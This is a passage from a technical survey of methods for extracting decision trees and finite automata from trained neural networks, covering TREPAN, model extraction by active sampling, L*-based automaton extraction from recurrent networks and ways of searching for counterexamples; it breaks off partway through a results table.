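*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, NIPS 1995) presented the successor, TREPAN. An ordinary tree learner such as C4.5 picks the test that best separates the classes, splits the data on it, and repeats the process on each branch. Four even splits of a 303-patient dataset leave about 19 patients at each node, too few to choose a good test. TREPAN makes up the shortfall by generating new inputs and using the network to classify them.

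To generate an instance for a node, TREPAN draws a random value for every feature so that the instance satisfies the tests on the path from the root, then queries the network on it. The values come from each feature's distribution in the training data, estimated with frequency counts for discrete features and a smoothed curve for continuous ones. To choose each test, TREPAN uses at least 1,000 instances, counting both training examples and generated ones.

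TREPAN ignores dependencies between features because it draws each one separately. If a medical data set recorded sex and pregnancy, the invented patients would include pregnant men, and the network's answers on them would help shape the tree. The version in Craven's thesis reduces this problem. When a statistical test finds that the feature distributions at a node differ from those higher in the tree, it re-estimates them from the training examples that reach that node. After a split on sex, the male branch would then contain no pregnancies.

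Each node can hold an m-of-n test. The three-input network from the first worked example, which outputs yes when at least two inputs are 1, can be written as a single test of this kind, "2 of x1, x2, x3", whereas the refinement loop needed five tests. TREPAN starts from the best single condition and adds more, each time keeping m the same or raising it by one, as long as the test improves. The thesis version judges a test by its information gain, which is how much it reduces uncertainty about the network's answer. With all eight inputs as data, x1 alone has a gain of 0.19 bits, "1 of x1, x2" has 0.31, and "2 of x1, x2, x3" has 1 bit, which leaves no uncertainty.

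A new node becomes a leaf if TREPAN is 95 per cent confident that the network gives the same answer on at least 95 per cent of the inputs that arrive there. It keeps querying until it can decide. When every answer agrees, a formula in the thesis gives the number of instances it needs:

m = z²(1 − ε)/ε.

With ε = 0.05 and z = 1.645 (for 95 per cent confidence), m is 52. Growth also stops when the tree reaches a size limit. Craven and Shavlik set this limit at 15 internal nodes, the number in a complete tree four levels deep.

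### Which node to expand first

With a size limit, the order of growth matters. TREPAN expands the node with the highest score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. The score is therefore the share of all inputs that arrive at n and get the wrong answer. Added up over the leaves, the scores give the tree's total disagreement with the network, on the inputs that TREPAN samples.

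Suppose one node has a reach of 0.30 and a fidelity of 0.90, and another has a reach of 0.05 and a fidelity of 0.50. The first scores 0.030 and the second 0.025, so TREPAN expands the first, even though the tree agrees with the network on only half the inputs that reach the second. If the split produces two children, each with a reach of 0.15 and a fidelity of 0.92, they score 0.012 each and TREPAN expands the second node next. But if one child scores 0.028, TREPAN expands that child first, and the tree may reach its limit before the second node is expanded.

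This order is sensible for raising average fidelity but poor for a user who cares most about the 5 per cent, say patients with an unusual condition. The score also doesn't measure how much a split would help. One test might correct all the errors in the rare node, while those in the common node might follow no simple pattern.

### Results on four data sets

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer. The networks diagnosed heart disease, recognised promoters (DNA sequences that start the reading of a gene), recognised protein-coding DNA, and predicted the party of members of Congress from their votes. C4.5 learned its trees directly from the data. The last column gives the total number of conditions in a tree's tests, so an m-of-n test adds n to the total.

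| Data set | TREPAN's fidelity | Accuracy: network / TREPAN / C4.5 | Internal nodes: TREPAN / C4.5 | Conditions: TREPAN / C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5 / 81.8 / 71.0% | 11.8 / 17.5 | 20.8 / 17.5 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 90.6 / 87.6 / 84.4% | 9.2 / 11.2 | 23.8 / 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 94.1 / 91.4 / 90.3% | 10.0 / 155.0 | 36.0 / 155.0 |
| Voting | 95.9% | 92.2 / 90.8 / 89.2% | 11.2 / 20.1 | 20.8 / 20.1 |

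TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every data set, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The protein-coding tree is the most impressive, with 10 nodes to C4.5's 155.

The fidelity figures need a baseline. On a yes-or-no task, two models can disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong. On the voting data, C4.5's tree, built without querying the network, is wrong on 10.8 per cent of cases and the network on 7.8 per cent, so the two must agree on at least 81.4 per cent. On promoters, the same calculation gives at least 75 per cent, while TREPAN's tree agrees with the network on 85.7 per cent. TREPAN's trees do copy the networks, but the raw figures overstate how much.

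The thesis repeats the experiment with 10,000 instances per node and a limit of 31 nodes. Fidelity rose by between 0.9 and 3.4 points on the four data sets. The largest gain was on promoters, where fidelity reached 89.1 per cent. Craven had changed other parts of the algorithm too, so not all of the gain comes from the extra queries. The promoter tree had fewer than 12 nodes on average but more than 105 conditions, compared with seven in C4.5's tree, so node counts alone can make a tree look more readable than it is.

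In another experiment, Craven extracted a tree from a network that forecast the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, treating the network's output as a prediction of "up" or "down". The first node brought fidelity close to 80 per cent, and growing the tree to 31 nodes did not significantly improve on that, so the tree still disagreed with the network on about one day in five. Craven nevertheless argues from simulated trading profits that the tree had captured much of the network's underlying structure.

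### What one disagreement check would change

TREPAN learns from queries but does not run a full refinement loop. It uses only membership queries, never searches for disagreements between the finished tree and the network, and never revises a test once it has chosen it. Of the five steps in the loop described earlier, it carries out only data collection and hypothesis fitting. The score f(n) steers growth towards nodes with many errors, and the thesis version can use held-out data to choose the tree size with the highest fidelity, but neither step uses a particular disagreement to correct the tree.

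Suppose half of all inputs arrive at one leaf, and the network gives the opposite answer on 2 per cent of them. The leaf still passes its test, which accepts anything above 95 per cent agreement. A final check could draw 369 inputs, the number from the earlier formula for a tolerance of 1 per cent, and run both models on each. The inputs on which the models disagree make up 1 per cent of the total, so the check would miss them all with a probability of only about 2.5 per cent. It would also use few inputs compared with the 1,000 instances that TREPAN considers for every test.

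Once the check has found a counterexample, the learner can reopen that leaf and draw 1,000 new instances under its constraints. About 20 of them will fall in the pocket. If a simple condition such as "x7 is above 0.9" describes the pocket, those 20 should be enough to find the condition, and one counterexample then leads to a correction for 1 per cent of all inputs. If the pocket consists of scattered, unrelated points, the new test will correct little beyond the points in the sample.

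Reopening a leaf after the check finds a disagreement would leave a bad test near the root in place, and replacing that test requires refitting the whole tree. If the tree has already reached its size limit, a new test can be added only by removing another. A check that draws each feature separately, as TREPAN does, could also miss disagreements on realistic combinations of features. Held-out real data or a deliberate search for disagreements would be a better source of inputs, and for some models a solver can make that search exhaustive.

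### Better samples, but still a greedy tree

Bastani and colleagues also sample under a node's constraints, but they model the data with a mixture of Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clusters that each have their own mean and spread for every feature. Features are independent within a cluster, but the means can differ between clusters, so the mixture captures many of the dependencies between features that TREPAN misses.

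At a node, the constraints reduce to a lower limit s and an upper limit t for each feature. The algorithm multiplies the weight of each cluster by the share of the cluster that lies inside the limits,

new weight ∝ old weight × ∏ [Φ((t − μ)/σ) − Φ((s − μ)/σ)],

where the product runs over the features, μ and σ are the cluster's mean and spread for that feature, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It then picks a cluster according to the new weights and draws every feature from that cluster, within the limits. Suppose patients fall into two equally large clusters with mean ages of 40 and 70 and a spread of 10 years. At a node that requires an age above 60, the older cluster contributes about 97 per cent of the samples. Their blood pressure and other features then come from the older cluster too.

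As a baseline, Bastani and colleagues used CART, a standard tree learner, to fit a tree to the model's answers on the training data alone. Both trees had 31 nodes. Active sampling did better on all five problems, but only slightly on the one neural network classifier, where its F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms), measured against the network's answers, was 0.913 compared with 0.905 for the baseline. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) added a user study and a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. Users found the trees at least as interpretable as those of several baselines, and a physician confirmed a causal problem that the trees had revealed.

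On the cart-pole task, the actively sampled tree agreed with the original policy on 86.8 per cent of test cases, compared with 83.8 per cent for the baseline. But as controllers, they earned rewards of 190.0 and 35.6 out of 200, respectively. This is probably because a wrong push changes which states the controller reaches next, so errors can compound, and agreement on a fixed test set doesn't measure that. VIPER, a later extractor for control policies, addresses this by training on states that the tree itself reaches.

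The convergence theorem mentioned earlier concerns the gap between the extracted tree T and the ideal greedy tree T*. For any ε and δ, there is a number of samples n for which

Pr[T(x) ≠ T*(x)] ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that T* is well defined and that the density of the inputs is bounded, continuous and zero outside some finite region. A Gaussian mixture meets the last condition only if one cuts off its tails. The theorem doesn't say how large n has to be, and the network appears in it only through T*.

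T* can be a bad copy of the network. Suppose the network outputs 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1, and 0 otherwise. The inputs x1 and x2 are independent, and each is 1 half the time. Two more inputs, x3 and x4, have no effect on the network, but in the data x3 happens to match its output 65 per cent of the time and x4 60 per cent, independently of each other. Neither x1 nor x2 alone gives any information about the output, so a greedy learner tests x3 first and x4 next. With a limit of three tests, its tree agrees with the network on 65 per cent of inputs, however many samples it draws. A tree that tests x1 at the root and x2 on both branches agrees on every input.

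Small trees can also omit inputs that affect the model's predictions. Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from ten random forests that predicted students' grades, with gender among the inputs. In the seven forests whose trees included gender, changing a student's gender moved the predicted grade by 0.49 points out of 20 on average. In the other three, it still moved the grade by 0.25 points, so a reader relying on those trees alone would have wrongly concluded that gender had no effect.

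### Thresholds from counterfactual points

A tree also needs accurate thresholds, and random samples locate them only roughly. In *Supervised Feature Compression based on Counterfactual Analysis*, Piccialli, Romero Morales and Salvatore (2022) use counterfactual points to find the model's decision boundary directly. A counterfactual point is the closest input to a given one that makes the model switch its answer. Unlike a counterexample, it doesn't depend on a surrogate, because both answers come from the original model.

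Their method takes training points that the model classifies correctly and uses an optimisation solver to find a counterfactual for each. The cost of a change grows with the number of features that it alters and with the size of the alterations, so most features stay as they are. A feature that does change gives a threshold

t = x′ + ε·sign(x − x′),

where x is the original value, x′ is the counterfactual value and ε is the smallest gap between two values of that feature in the training data. If a loan model refuses an applicant with a (scaled) income of 0.40 and would accept one with 0.55, and ε is 0.01, the threshold is 0.54, just on the refusal side. The method collects the thresholds from all the points, drops the rarer ones if the user wants a simpler tree, and fits a tree that may use only those that remain. With so few candidates, an exact solver can find the best small tree, which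 avoids the greedy choices of CART.

Piccialli and colleagues limited their trees to three levels. On six data sets, keeping all the thresholds gave about the same accuracy as an existing method that takes its thresholds from the splits of a tree ensemble. Keeping only the most frequent 30 per cent or so preserved accuracy on every data set except one, called magic. In magic, almost 20 per cent of the training points fell in cells between thresholds where most points belonged to the opposite class, so no tree built on those thresholds could classify more than about 80 per cent of the training points correctly.

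There is little evidence for neural networks. These experiments used an ensemble of 100 one-split trees, for which the solver finds each counterfactual in about a hundredth of a second, but a neural network does not fit the same kind of optimisation problem. The final tree also learned from the true labels in the data instead of the model's answers, so the results measure accuracy, not fidelity. A cruder search would work on any network. It starts with two inputs that differ in one feature and get different answers, and repeatedly halves the interval between them. After ten membership queries, the interval is about a thousandth of its original length and still contains a point where the answer changes, though this may not be the nearest such point. Rivest and Schapire used the same halving method on strings.

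Precise thresholds help most when the boundary runs parallel to the axes. Suppose two features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the network outputs yes when x1 + x2 is greater than 1. The output then switches at x1 = 1 − x2, so no single threshold on x1 works for all inputs. A tree with one feature per test can only approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase. A staircase of k equal steps takes 2k − 1 tests and disagrees with the network on 1/(4k) of the inputs. Agreement on 99 per cent of inputs takes 49 tests, and 99.9 per cent takes 499. A refinement loop would keep finding counterexamples along the diagonal and adding steps, so the tree would converge on the network only by growing without limit.

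## Extracting automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network reads a string one symbol at a time, as a DFA does. It keeps a list of numbers, the state vector, and computes a new one from the old vector h and the next symbol x:

h_t = g(h_{t−1}, x_t),

starting from a fixed vector h_0. When the string ends, a classifier turns the last vector into "accept" or "reject". Such a network is already a kind of automaton, with vectors for states, but the number of vectors it can reach may be infinite. In their 2018 paper, Weiss and colleagues made a network of this kind the teacher for L*. The network answers membership queries directly. For equivalence queries they look inside it and use its state vectors to search for counterexamples.

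### Partitions fixed in advance

If two strings leave a network with exactly the same state vector, it will respond the same way to any continuation of them, so an extractor can safely merge them into one state. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), a study of networks that learn parity, builds its automata this way, with one state per distinct vector. But many networks almost never return to the same vector, so most extractors merge nearby vectors. These merges are guesses, because nearby vectors can still lead to different outputs a few symbols later.

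Omlin and Giles proposed the classic version in 1996. They divide the range of each number in the state vector into q equal intervals, which splits the space of d-dimensional vectors into q^d cells, and treat each cell as a state. The extractor starts in the cell that contains h_0. It feeds the network each symbol of the alphabet from h_0 and records which cells the new vectors fall into. It then does the same from each new cell, using only the first vector that reached it, and stops when it finds no new cells. A cell is an accepting state if the network accepts the first vector that reached it.

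Omlin and Giles demonstrated extraction by quantization on networks with eight hidden values, where splitting each value's range into q = 2 intervals gives 256 cells. With 50 values, the same split gives about 10^15 cells. Weiss and colleagues gave the method 1,000 seconds on each of nine networks trained on ten-state automata, but it did not extract a complete DFA from any of them. The partial DFAs often had more than 60,000 states and covered almost no strings of length 1,000. They often agreed with the network on more than 99 per cent of the strings they did cover, but possibly only because nearly every hidden-state vector had its own cell.

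Clustering keeps the automaton small. The k-means algorithm sorts a sample of state vectors into groups around K centres, and the extractor then explores the groups as before. The user must choose K, and *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) found that extraction never yields the correct DFA when K is smaller than that DFA's number of states. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) varied K from 3 to 15 over 130 trials per network and grammar. At small K, the result depended heavily on the network's initial state vector, even when the network scored 100 per cent on its test set.

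Both methods assume that the vectors of a well-trained network already lie in separate regions that correspond to the states of some DFA, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their experiments support this assumption for second-order networks, whose updates multiply state values by input values. For most other types, extraction got worse as the grammar became more complex.

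Quantization and clustering fix the partition before extraction begins, so they cannot detect when a cell mixes vectors that the network treats differently. Users therefore run the extractor with several settings and keep the DFA that scores best.

### A partition that splits on evidence

Weiss and colleagues start with a single cell that holds every state vector, and split a cell only when they find from the network's outputs that it is too coarse. At any moment the partition defines an automaton, called the abstraction, through the same exploration that Omlin and Giles used. The hypothesis from L* is a second automaton meant to describe the same network. A program can compare the two automata, and wherever they disagree, at least one must be wrong about the network. A few membership queries to the network are enough to find the error.

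The oracle explores both automata in parallel:

1. Put h_0 in a queue and pair its cell with the start state of the hypothesis.
2. Take the next vector from the queue. If the network's answer differs from that of the paired hypothesis state, return the string that led there as a counterexample. This is a classification conflict.
3. If the search has already explored the transitions out of this cell, go back to step 2. Otherwise apply each symbol both to the vector and to the hypothesis state.
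4. Pair the cell of each new vector with the hypothesis state that the same symbol leads to, and add the vector to the queue. If an explored cell already has a different partner, there is a clustering conflict, which the oracle resolves before going on.
5. When the queue is empty, accept the hypothesis.

In a clustering conflict, two strings reach the same cell but different states of the hypothesis. L* proposes only minimal automata, so there is a suffix after which the hypothesis classifies the two strings differently, while the abstraction must classify them the same. The oracle appends this suffix to every string that has reached the cell and runs the network on the results. If the hypothesis classifies any of them differently from the network, that string goes back to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise, the cell has merged vectors that the network distinguishes, so the oracle splits the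 cell and restarts the exploration.

The oracle returns the shortest counterexample available, because long ones often made the hypothesis much larger without making it generalise better.

The oracle splits a cell by training a support vector machine to separate the newly arrived vector from the conflicting ones. This classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. With the kernel that Weiss and colleagues chose, the boundary can curve around the new vector and leave room for others that behave like it. Each split adds exactly one cell, regardless of the vectors' dimension, so the abstraction grows slowly. The classifiers form a decision tree whose leaves are the cells. If a classifier fails to separate all the vectors, a later conflict can trigger another split.

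### Why the first split is different

Adding one cell at a time can make the oracle accept a wrong hypothesis. For example, suppose a network with two state values has perfectly learned the language from the discussion of L*, in which the number of *a*s is a multiple of three. Each *b* leaves the network's state vector unchanged.

| Remainder when the number of *a*s is divided by 3 | State vector | Network's answer |
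|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | accept |
| 1 | (1, 0.8) | reject |
| 2 | (1, 0) | reject |

The first hypothesis, A1, accepts exactly the strings with no *a*. The search begins in the only cell, paired with A1's accepting state. After *a*, the network's vector is still in that cell but A1 has moved to its rejecting state, so the same cell is now paired with two A1 states, which is a clustering conflict. The empty suffix separates these two states, so the oracle runs the network on the empty string and on *a*. The network agrees with A1 on both, so the oracle splits the cell.

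A support vector machine puts the boundary halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 0.8). The network reaches the vector (1, 0) after *aa*, which is nearer to the second point and so falls in the second cell. The search resumes and finds that *a* leads to the second cell and every further symbol stays there, just as A1 stays in its rejecting state. The queue empties and the oracle accepts A1, although A1 wrongly rejects *aaa*. The search never computed the vector after *aaa* because it explores each cell from only one vector, and it had already explored the second cell from the vector after *a*.

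Weiss and colleagues therefore make the first split much more aggressive. They take the d state values in which the new vector differs most from the average of the others, and cut each in the middle of the gap. This can create up to 2^d cells, or 1,024 for the depth of 10 they used throughout their experiments. In the example, with d = 2, the cuts fall at 0.5 on the first value and 0.4 on the second, and (1, 0) gets its own cell. From there, another *a* returns the network to the starting cell while A1 stays in its rejecting state. The oracle tests the strings that have reached the starting cell, finds that the network accepts *aaa* and A1 does not, and returns *aaa*. L* then builds the correct three-state automaton.

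The user also supplies one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects, and the oracle checks every hypothesis against them. This rules out one-state automata. The check would not have helped here, since A1 classifies both the empty string and *a* correctly.

### Real counterexamples, uncertain acceptance

Every counterexample from this oracle is real because the network has classified the string before L* receives it. Every split is based on strings that the network treated differently, whereas a badly chosen fixed partition can produce states that don't correspond to anything in the network.

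Acceptance is much weaker evidence because it shows only that the hypothesis and the abstraction agree, and both can be wrong about the network in the same way, as they were about *aaa*. Weiss and colleagues point this out and leave a guarantee to future work.

Random sampling at least gives a bound on how often the two models can differ under a known distribution, while the search through state vectors gives no such bound, however many cells it visits. It would be sensible to use both, with random strings as a final check on any automaton the oracle accepts. A1 would almost certainly fail this check within two dozen strings of length ten.

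### Small regular languages

The standard benchmark for these methods is the Tomita grammars, a set of seven languages over the symbols 0 and 1. They include the strings made only of repeated "10", the strings that never contain "000", and the strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The correct automata have at most six states. Weiss and colleagues trained one gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, a common type of recurrent network, on each grammar. Their method extracted and accepted the correct DFA for each of the seven in under two seconds.

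A harder test used 54 randomly generated DFAs with five or ten states, over alphabets of three or five letters. Half the networks were GRUs and half were LSTMs, another common type, and each extraction had a 30-second limit. In 36 cases, extraction recovered the automaton the network had been trained on. The table shows four of the 18 groups, with three networks in each. Agreement is measured between the extracted automaton and the network on random strings of length 1,000.

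| Network | Hidden size | Target: states / letters | States extracted | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 500 | 5 / 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 99.90% |
| GRU | 50 | 5 / 5 | 150, 93, 5 | 99.86% |
| GRU | 50 | 10 / 3 | 11, 11, 155 | 99.93% |
| LSTM | 100 | 5 / 3 | 5, 5, 2 | 93.46% |

Weiss and colleagues say the extraction reached equivalence in all 36 cases, but this conflicts with their table, in which 22 of the 54 runs hit the time limit. At least nine of those 22 returned an automaton of the right size. In these runs, L* had apparently proposed the right automaton, but time ran out while the oracle was still checking it, so it was never accepted. The number of correct automata is still impressive.

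When L* extracts an automaton with 150 states for a five-state language, the extra states more likely reflect small irregularities in the network than a fault in the extractor, since L* adds a state only when it has evidence for one. The network agrees with the five-state language on nearly all strings but differs on a few.

The two-state automaton in the last row is an example of the premature acceptance described above, on a real network. The other two automata in its group were nearly perfect, but this one agreed with its network on only about 80 per cent of strings. Testing it on twenty random strings would have had an almost 99 per cent chance of exposing the disagreement. Weiss and colleagues suggest increasing the depth of the first split when sampling shows that the accepted automaton is too simple.

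### Balanced parentheses

The most informative experiment uses a language that no DFA can describe. The language contains every string of parentheses and the letters *a* to *z* in which the parentheses balance. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on about 44,700 strings each, with nesting up to depth 11, until both classified their training sets perfectly. They then ran L* for 400 seconds on each network with two oracles, their own and one that tried up to 1,000 random strings of each length, shortest first.

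| Network | Oracle | Agreement on the training set | Nesting depth reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | state vectors | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | random sampling | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | state vectors | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random sampling | 94.19% | 3 |

Random sampling does badly because balanced strings with deep nesting are rare. The shortest string nested two deep is (()), one of 614,656 strings of length four, so a sample of 1,000 random strings of that length would have about a 1 in 600 chance of including it. Longer strings offer more chances for such nesting, and the random oracle found one nested two deep for the GRU after 32.6 seconds, but it found nothing more in the remaining time.

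The oracle based on state vectors found (()) in 1.2 seconds. It can be this quick because it can build the counterexample from one transition and a suffix that separates two hypothesis states, without having to guess a balanced string. Suppose the hypothesis handles nesting only to depth one, so it rejects anything that begins with "((", and the network's vectors after "(" and "((" fall into the same cell. The hypothesis is in different states after these two strings, and the suffix ")" separates them. The network accepts "()" and rejects "(()", as the hypothesis predicts, so the oracle splits the cell. The search then continues from "((" by appending ")". The network has one open parenthesis again, so its vector probably returns to the cell for "(", but the hypothesis is still in its rejecting state. The oracle appends the same suffix, and the network accepts (()) while the hypothesis rejects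 it.

For the GRU, the oracle returned ten counterexamples:

- The first was "))". L*'s initial hypothesis had merged a stray closing parenthesis with an unclosed opening one, so it accepted this string.
- Each of the next seven was a string nested one level deeper than the hypothesis could handle, and each raised the hypothesis by one level, from depth one to depth eight. The search times rose from 1.2 to 9.2 seconds.
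- The ninth was a string with unbalanced parentheses that the network wrongly accepted.
- After the tenth, L* had time for no further useful progress.

The ninth counterexample was a string that the network misclassified, although it had classified all 44,697 training strings correctly. The random oracle never found a mistake like it. After L* processed this counterexample, the next automaton was close to one for balanced parentheses up to some depth, but no longer exactly one. This made it a worse description of the language but a better description of the network.

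The table also shows that fidelity on the training set can reveal little about an automaton. An automaton limited to depth eight rejects every balanced string that is nested more deeply, of which there are infinitely many. Its 99.98 per cent agreement on the training set leaves only about nine disagreements, so such strings must have been very rare there. Clustering did worse on the same networks: with up to 100 clusters, k-means produced only automata that roughly resembled balanced parentheses to depth three and accepted some unbalanced strings.

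This experiment gives a mixed answer to whether such loops converge. Each counterexample corrected infinitely many strings but left infinitely many deeper ones uncorrected. For example, (()) corrected every string nested two deep with letters scattered through it. An automaton for depth k needs k + 2 states, so the surrogate grows by one state per round and stays readable for a long time, but the loop never ends if the network really counts. In the longer journal version of their paper, Weiss and colleagues note that some recurrent architectures can count.

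The time limit also mattered. For the LSTM, the nine searches that returned a counterexample took about 47 of the 400 seconds, and the run ended while L* was still processing the ninth. Most of the time seems to have gone into membership queries, whereas in the protocol experiments checking hypotheses took longer than building them. L* has to try every symbol from every state, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the method cannot scale to large alphabets. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) addresses this with automata that can read very large or infinite alphabets, such as vectors of real numbers.

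### Networks that output numbers

Many recurrent networks output a number or a probability instead of a yes or no. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) extracts automata from language models, which assign a probability to every possible next symbol. Each state of the automaton holds one such set of probabilities, and from each state, each symbol leads to exactly one next state.

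The observation table now contains probabilities. Since a network rarely produces the same probability twice, ordinary L* would create a new state for almost every string. The adapted algorithm treats two rows as equal if their corresponding entries differ by at most a tolerance t, usually 0.1. Unlike exact equality, this relation is not transitive. With t = 0.1, the value 0.30 matches 0.38, and 0.38 matches 0.46, but 0.30 does not match 0.46. The algorithm therefore has to sort the rows into groups in which every pair matches and each symbol leads to a single group.

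Weiss and colleagues went back to random sampling for the equivalence query, drawing at most 500 samples and checking every prefix of each. This recovered the exact structure of probabilistic versions of all seven Tomita grammars in about a minute each. It also recovered three languages, with nine, five and four states, in which the next symbol can depend on events arbitrarily far back.

The results were mixed on data from SPiCe, a competition in predicting the next symbol. On one synthetic language, the loop accepted an automaton with a single state, whose most likely next symbol differed from the network's in 37.6 per cent of cases. With a tolerance of 0.05 and no limit on how rare the strings it considered could be, the loop produced an automaton with 152 states, and the figure fell to 9.3 per cent. On most of the data from natural language, software and biology, a table of which symbol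 tends to follow the last few was closer to the network than the extracted automaton was. In one case, the table differed from the network on 7.9 per cent of predictions, while the extracted automaton, which had 4,999 states, differed on 44.2 per cent.

If the algorithm stops early, the automaton is still guaranteed to match the network, within the tolerance, on every string in the table. The table grows as the algorithm runs, so the guarantee covers more strings, but the automaton's fidelity over a distribution can stay flat or fall, as the first repair in the three-input example showed. Weiss and colleagues' conclusion that the surrogate improves for as long as the algorithm runs therefore holds only for the strings in the table.

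In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019) kept the search through state vectors. Their surrogate is a weighted automaton, which assigns a numerical weight to each of its states after reading a string. They fit a function that predicts these weights from the network's state vector. The search first extends the strings whose predicted weights are farthest from any already examined, and it stops exploring a region after enough visits. The search may never terminate if the predicted weights stay scattered.

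How much the new search improved on a plain breadth-first search depended on the training data. For networks trained on uniformly random strings, the two methods reached about the same error in about the same time, roughly 6,500 seconds. For networks trained only on strings that followed a certain pattern, the most restrictive version of the new search was the most accurate of all the methods tested. Okudono and colleagues suggest that the network behaves erratically on strings unlike its training data, and that counterexamples from among those strings do the surrogate more harm than good. Avoiding such strings is reasonable for a surrogate that will only see familiar inputs, but it also makes the search less likely to find mistakes such as the unbalanced string that the GRU accepted.

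Okudono and colleagues compare their method with the DFA version only in theory. Assigning each state vector to a cell is a special case of predicting a mixture of states, with all the weight on one state. The closest thing to an experimental comparison is their test on a weighted version of balanced parentheses, where the output rises with nesting depth. Their search recovered the structure to depth one with its usual setting and to depth two with a more thorough one. The DFA version reached depth eight, though on different networks and with a simpler output.

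## Choosing how to search for counterexamples

The counterexample oracle determines which errors the loop repairs and how strongly a search that finds no counterexamples supports the surrogate's accuracy. The choice of learner matters less. Muškardin (2024) points out in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* that automata learners differ in efficiency but all return the same model if the oracle finds every counterexample.

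| Search | Access it needs | What drives the cost | What it tends to miss | What it means if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | answers only | the tolerated error rate | rare disagreements | disagreement is probably rare under the sampled distribution |
| Tests built from the hypothesis | answers only | the size of the hypothesis | behaviour behind a long, specific sequence | little, without a bound on the network's states |
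| Search through network states | a recurrent network's state vectors | the number of states visited | errors that its guidance does not lead to | no measurable guarantee |
| Gradient search | weights, and continuous inputs | steps × starting points | pockets that no downhill path reaches | no measurable guarantee |
| Exact solver | weights and architecture | units that can switch on or off | nothing, if it finishes | proof for the region |

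### Random sampling

The sample-size formula given earlier follows from a short argument. Suppose the hypothesis and the network disagree on more than a share ε of the distribution. One random draw then misses the disagreement with probability less than 1 − ε, and n independent draws all miss it with probability less than

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn).

For a single check, it would be enough to make this at most δ. But a loop may run many checks, and each is another chance to accept a bad hypothesis. The solution is to allow an error probability of δ/2 at the first check, δ/4 at the second and δ/2^i at the i-th, since these add up to at most δ however long the loop runs. Solving e^(−εn) = δ/2^i for n gives

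n(i) = (1/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2).

With ε = δ = 0.005, this is 1,199 draws at the first check and 2,446 at the tenth. Each further round adds 139 draws. Making δ ten times smaller adds 461, while halving ε doubles the total, so extra confidence takes far fewer draws than extra precision. These are upper limits, because the oracle stops at the first disagreement and only the check that accepts the hypothesis uses all its draws.

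The number of rounds depends on the learner. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) note in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* that L\* finishes in fewer rounds than KV, Kearns and Vazirani's learner, which needs about one round per automaton state. For a 500-state automaton, KV's last check would take about 70,000 draws.

*Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) used this kind of guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), to extract automata from neural networks. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) uses a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which estimates the disagreement rate to within ε however many disagreements turn up. At ε = δ = 0.005, this test takes about 120,000 samples, a hundred times as many as the first check above.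 A loop that stops at the first disagreement doesn't need that estimate. The paper's printed formula swaps ε and δ, which gives the wrong sample size when they differ.

The guarantee does not cover inputs that the distribution rarely produces. Khmelnitsky and colleagues generate strings by stopping with a fixed probability p after each letter, which gives an average length of 1/p − 1. With p = 0.05 the average is 19 letters, and only about one string in 28,500 reaches 200, so a network that loses count after 200 letters would nearly always pass.

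Nesting is a harder case. Consider balanced parentheses mixed with the letters *a* to *z*, 28 symbols in all, and a hypothesis that is correct up to depth two but rejects every string nested more deeply. The shortest counterexample is ((())), the only one among the 28⁶ (about 482 million) strings of length six. There are more counterexamples at greater lengths, but they are still rare. In his experiments, Muškardin chose symbols uniformly and lengths evenly from 4 to 20, which makes about one string in 170,000 a counterexample. He set ε to 0.001 and δ to 0.01, so the third check draws at most 6,685 strings and has about a 4 per cent chance of finding one.

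The guarantee holds here, since the true disagreement rate is far below one in a thousand, but the surrogate is still wrong about every balanced string nested three deep. A user who cares about such strings has to sample from a distribution that contains them, for example by also testing held-out data, as Muškardin and colleagues did with their validation strings.

Random sampling tends to find the most common disagreements first, which is an advantage over more targeted searches. If one region of errors covers 1 per cent of inputs and another covers 0.01 per cent, a random draw is a hundred times as likely to hit the first. Early repairs therefore tend to be the ones that raise fidelity most.

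### Tests built from the hypothesis

The full W-method takes too much computation for most networks, so Muškardin used a randomised version, which fills the middle of each test with random letters instead of trying every combination. Each test starts from a known state of the hypothesis, so the tests are spread across the states found so far, whereas strings drawn from scratch mostly end in the states that are easiest to reach. For example, with balanced parentheses, half of the random strings that contain any parenthesis have a closing one first, and nothing later can balance them.

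Muškardin compared this search with random sampling and the state-vector search. The networks, which had two hidden layers of 50 units, had learned the Tomita grammars and classified all their training and validation strings correctly. Each extraction had a time limit of 500 seconds. The table gives the number of states in the final automaton, with the number of counterexamples in brackets.

| Tomita grammar | State-vector search | Random sampling | Tests built from the hypothesis |
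|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (1) | 25 (4) | 46 (11) |
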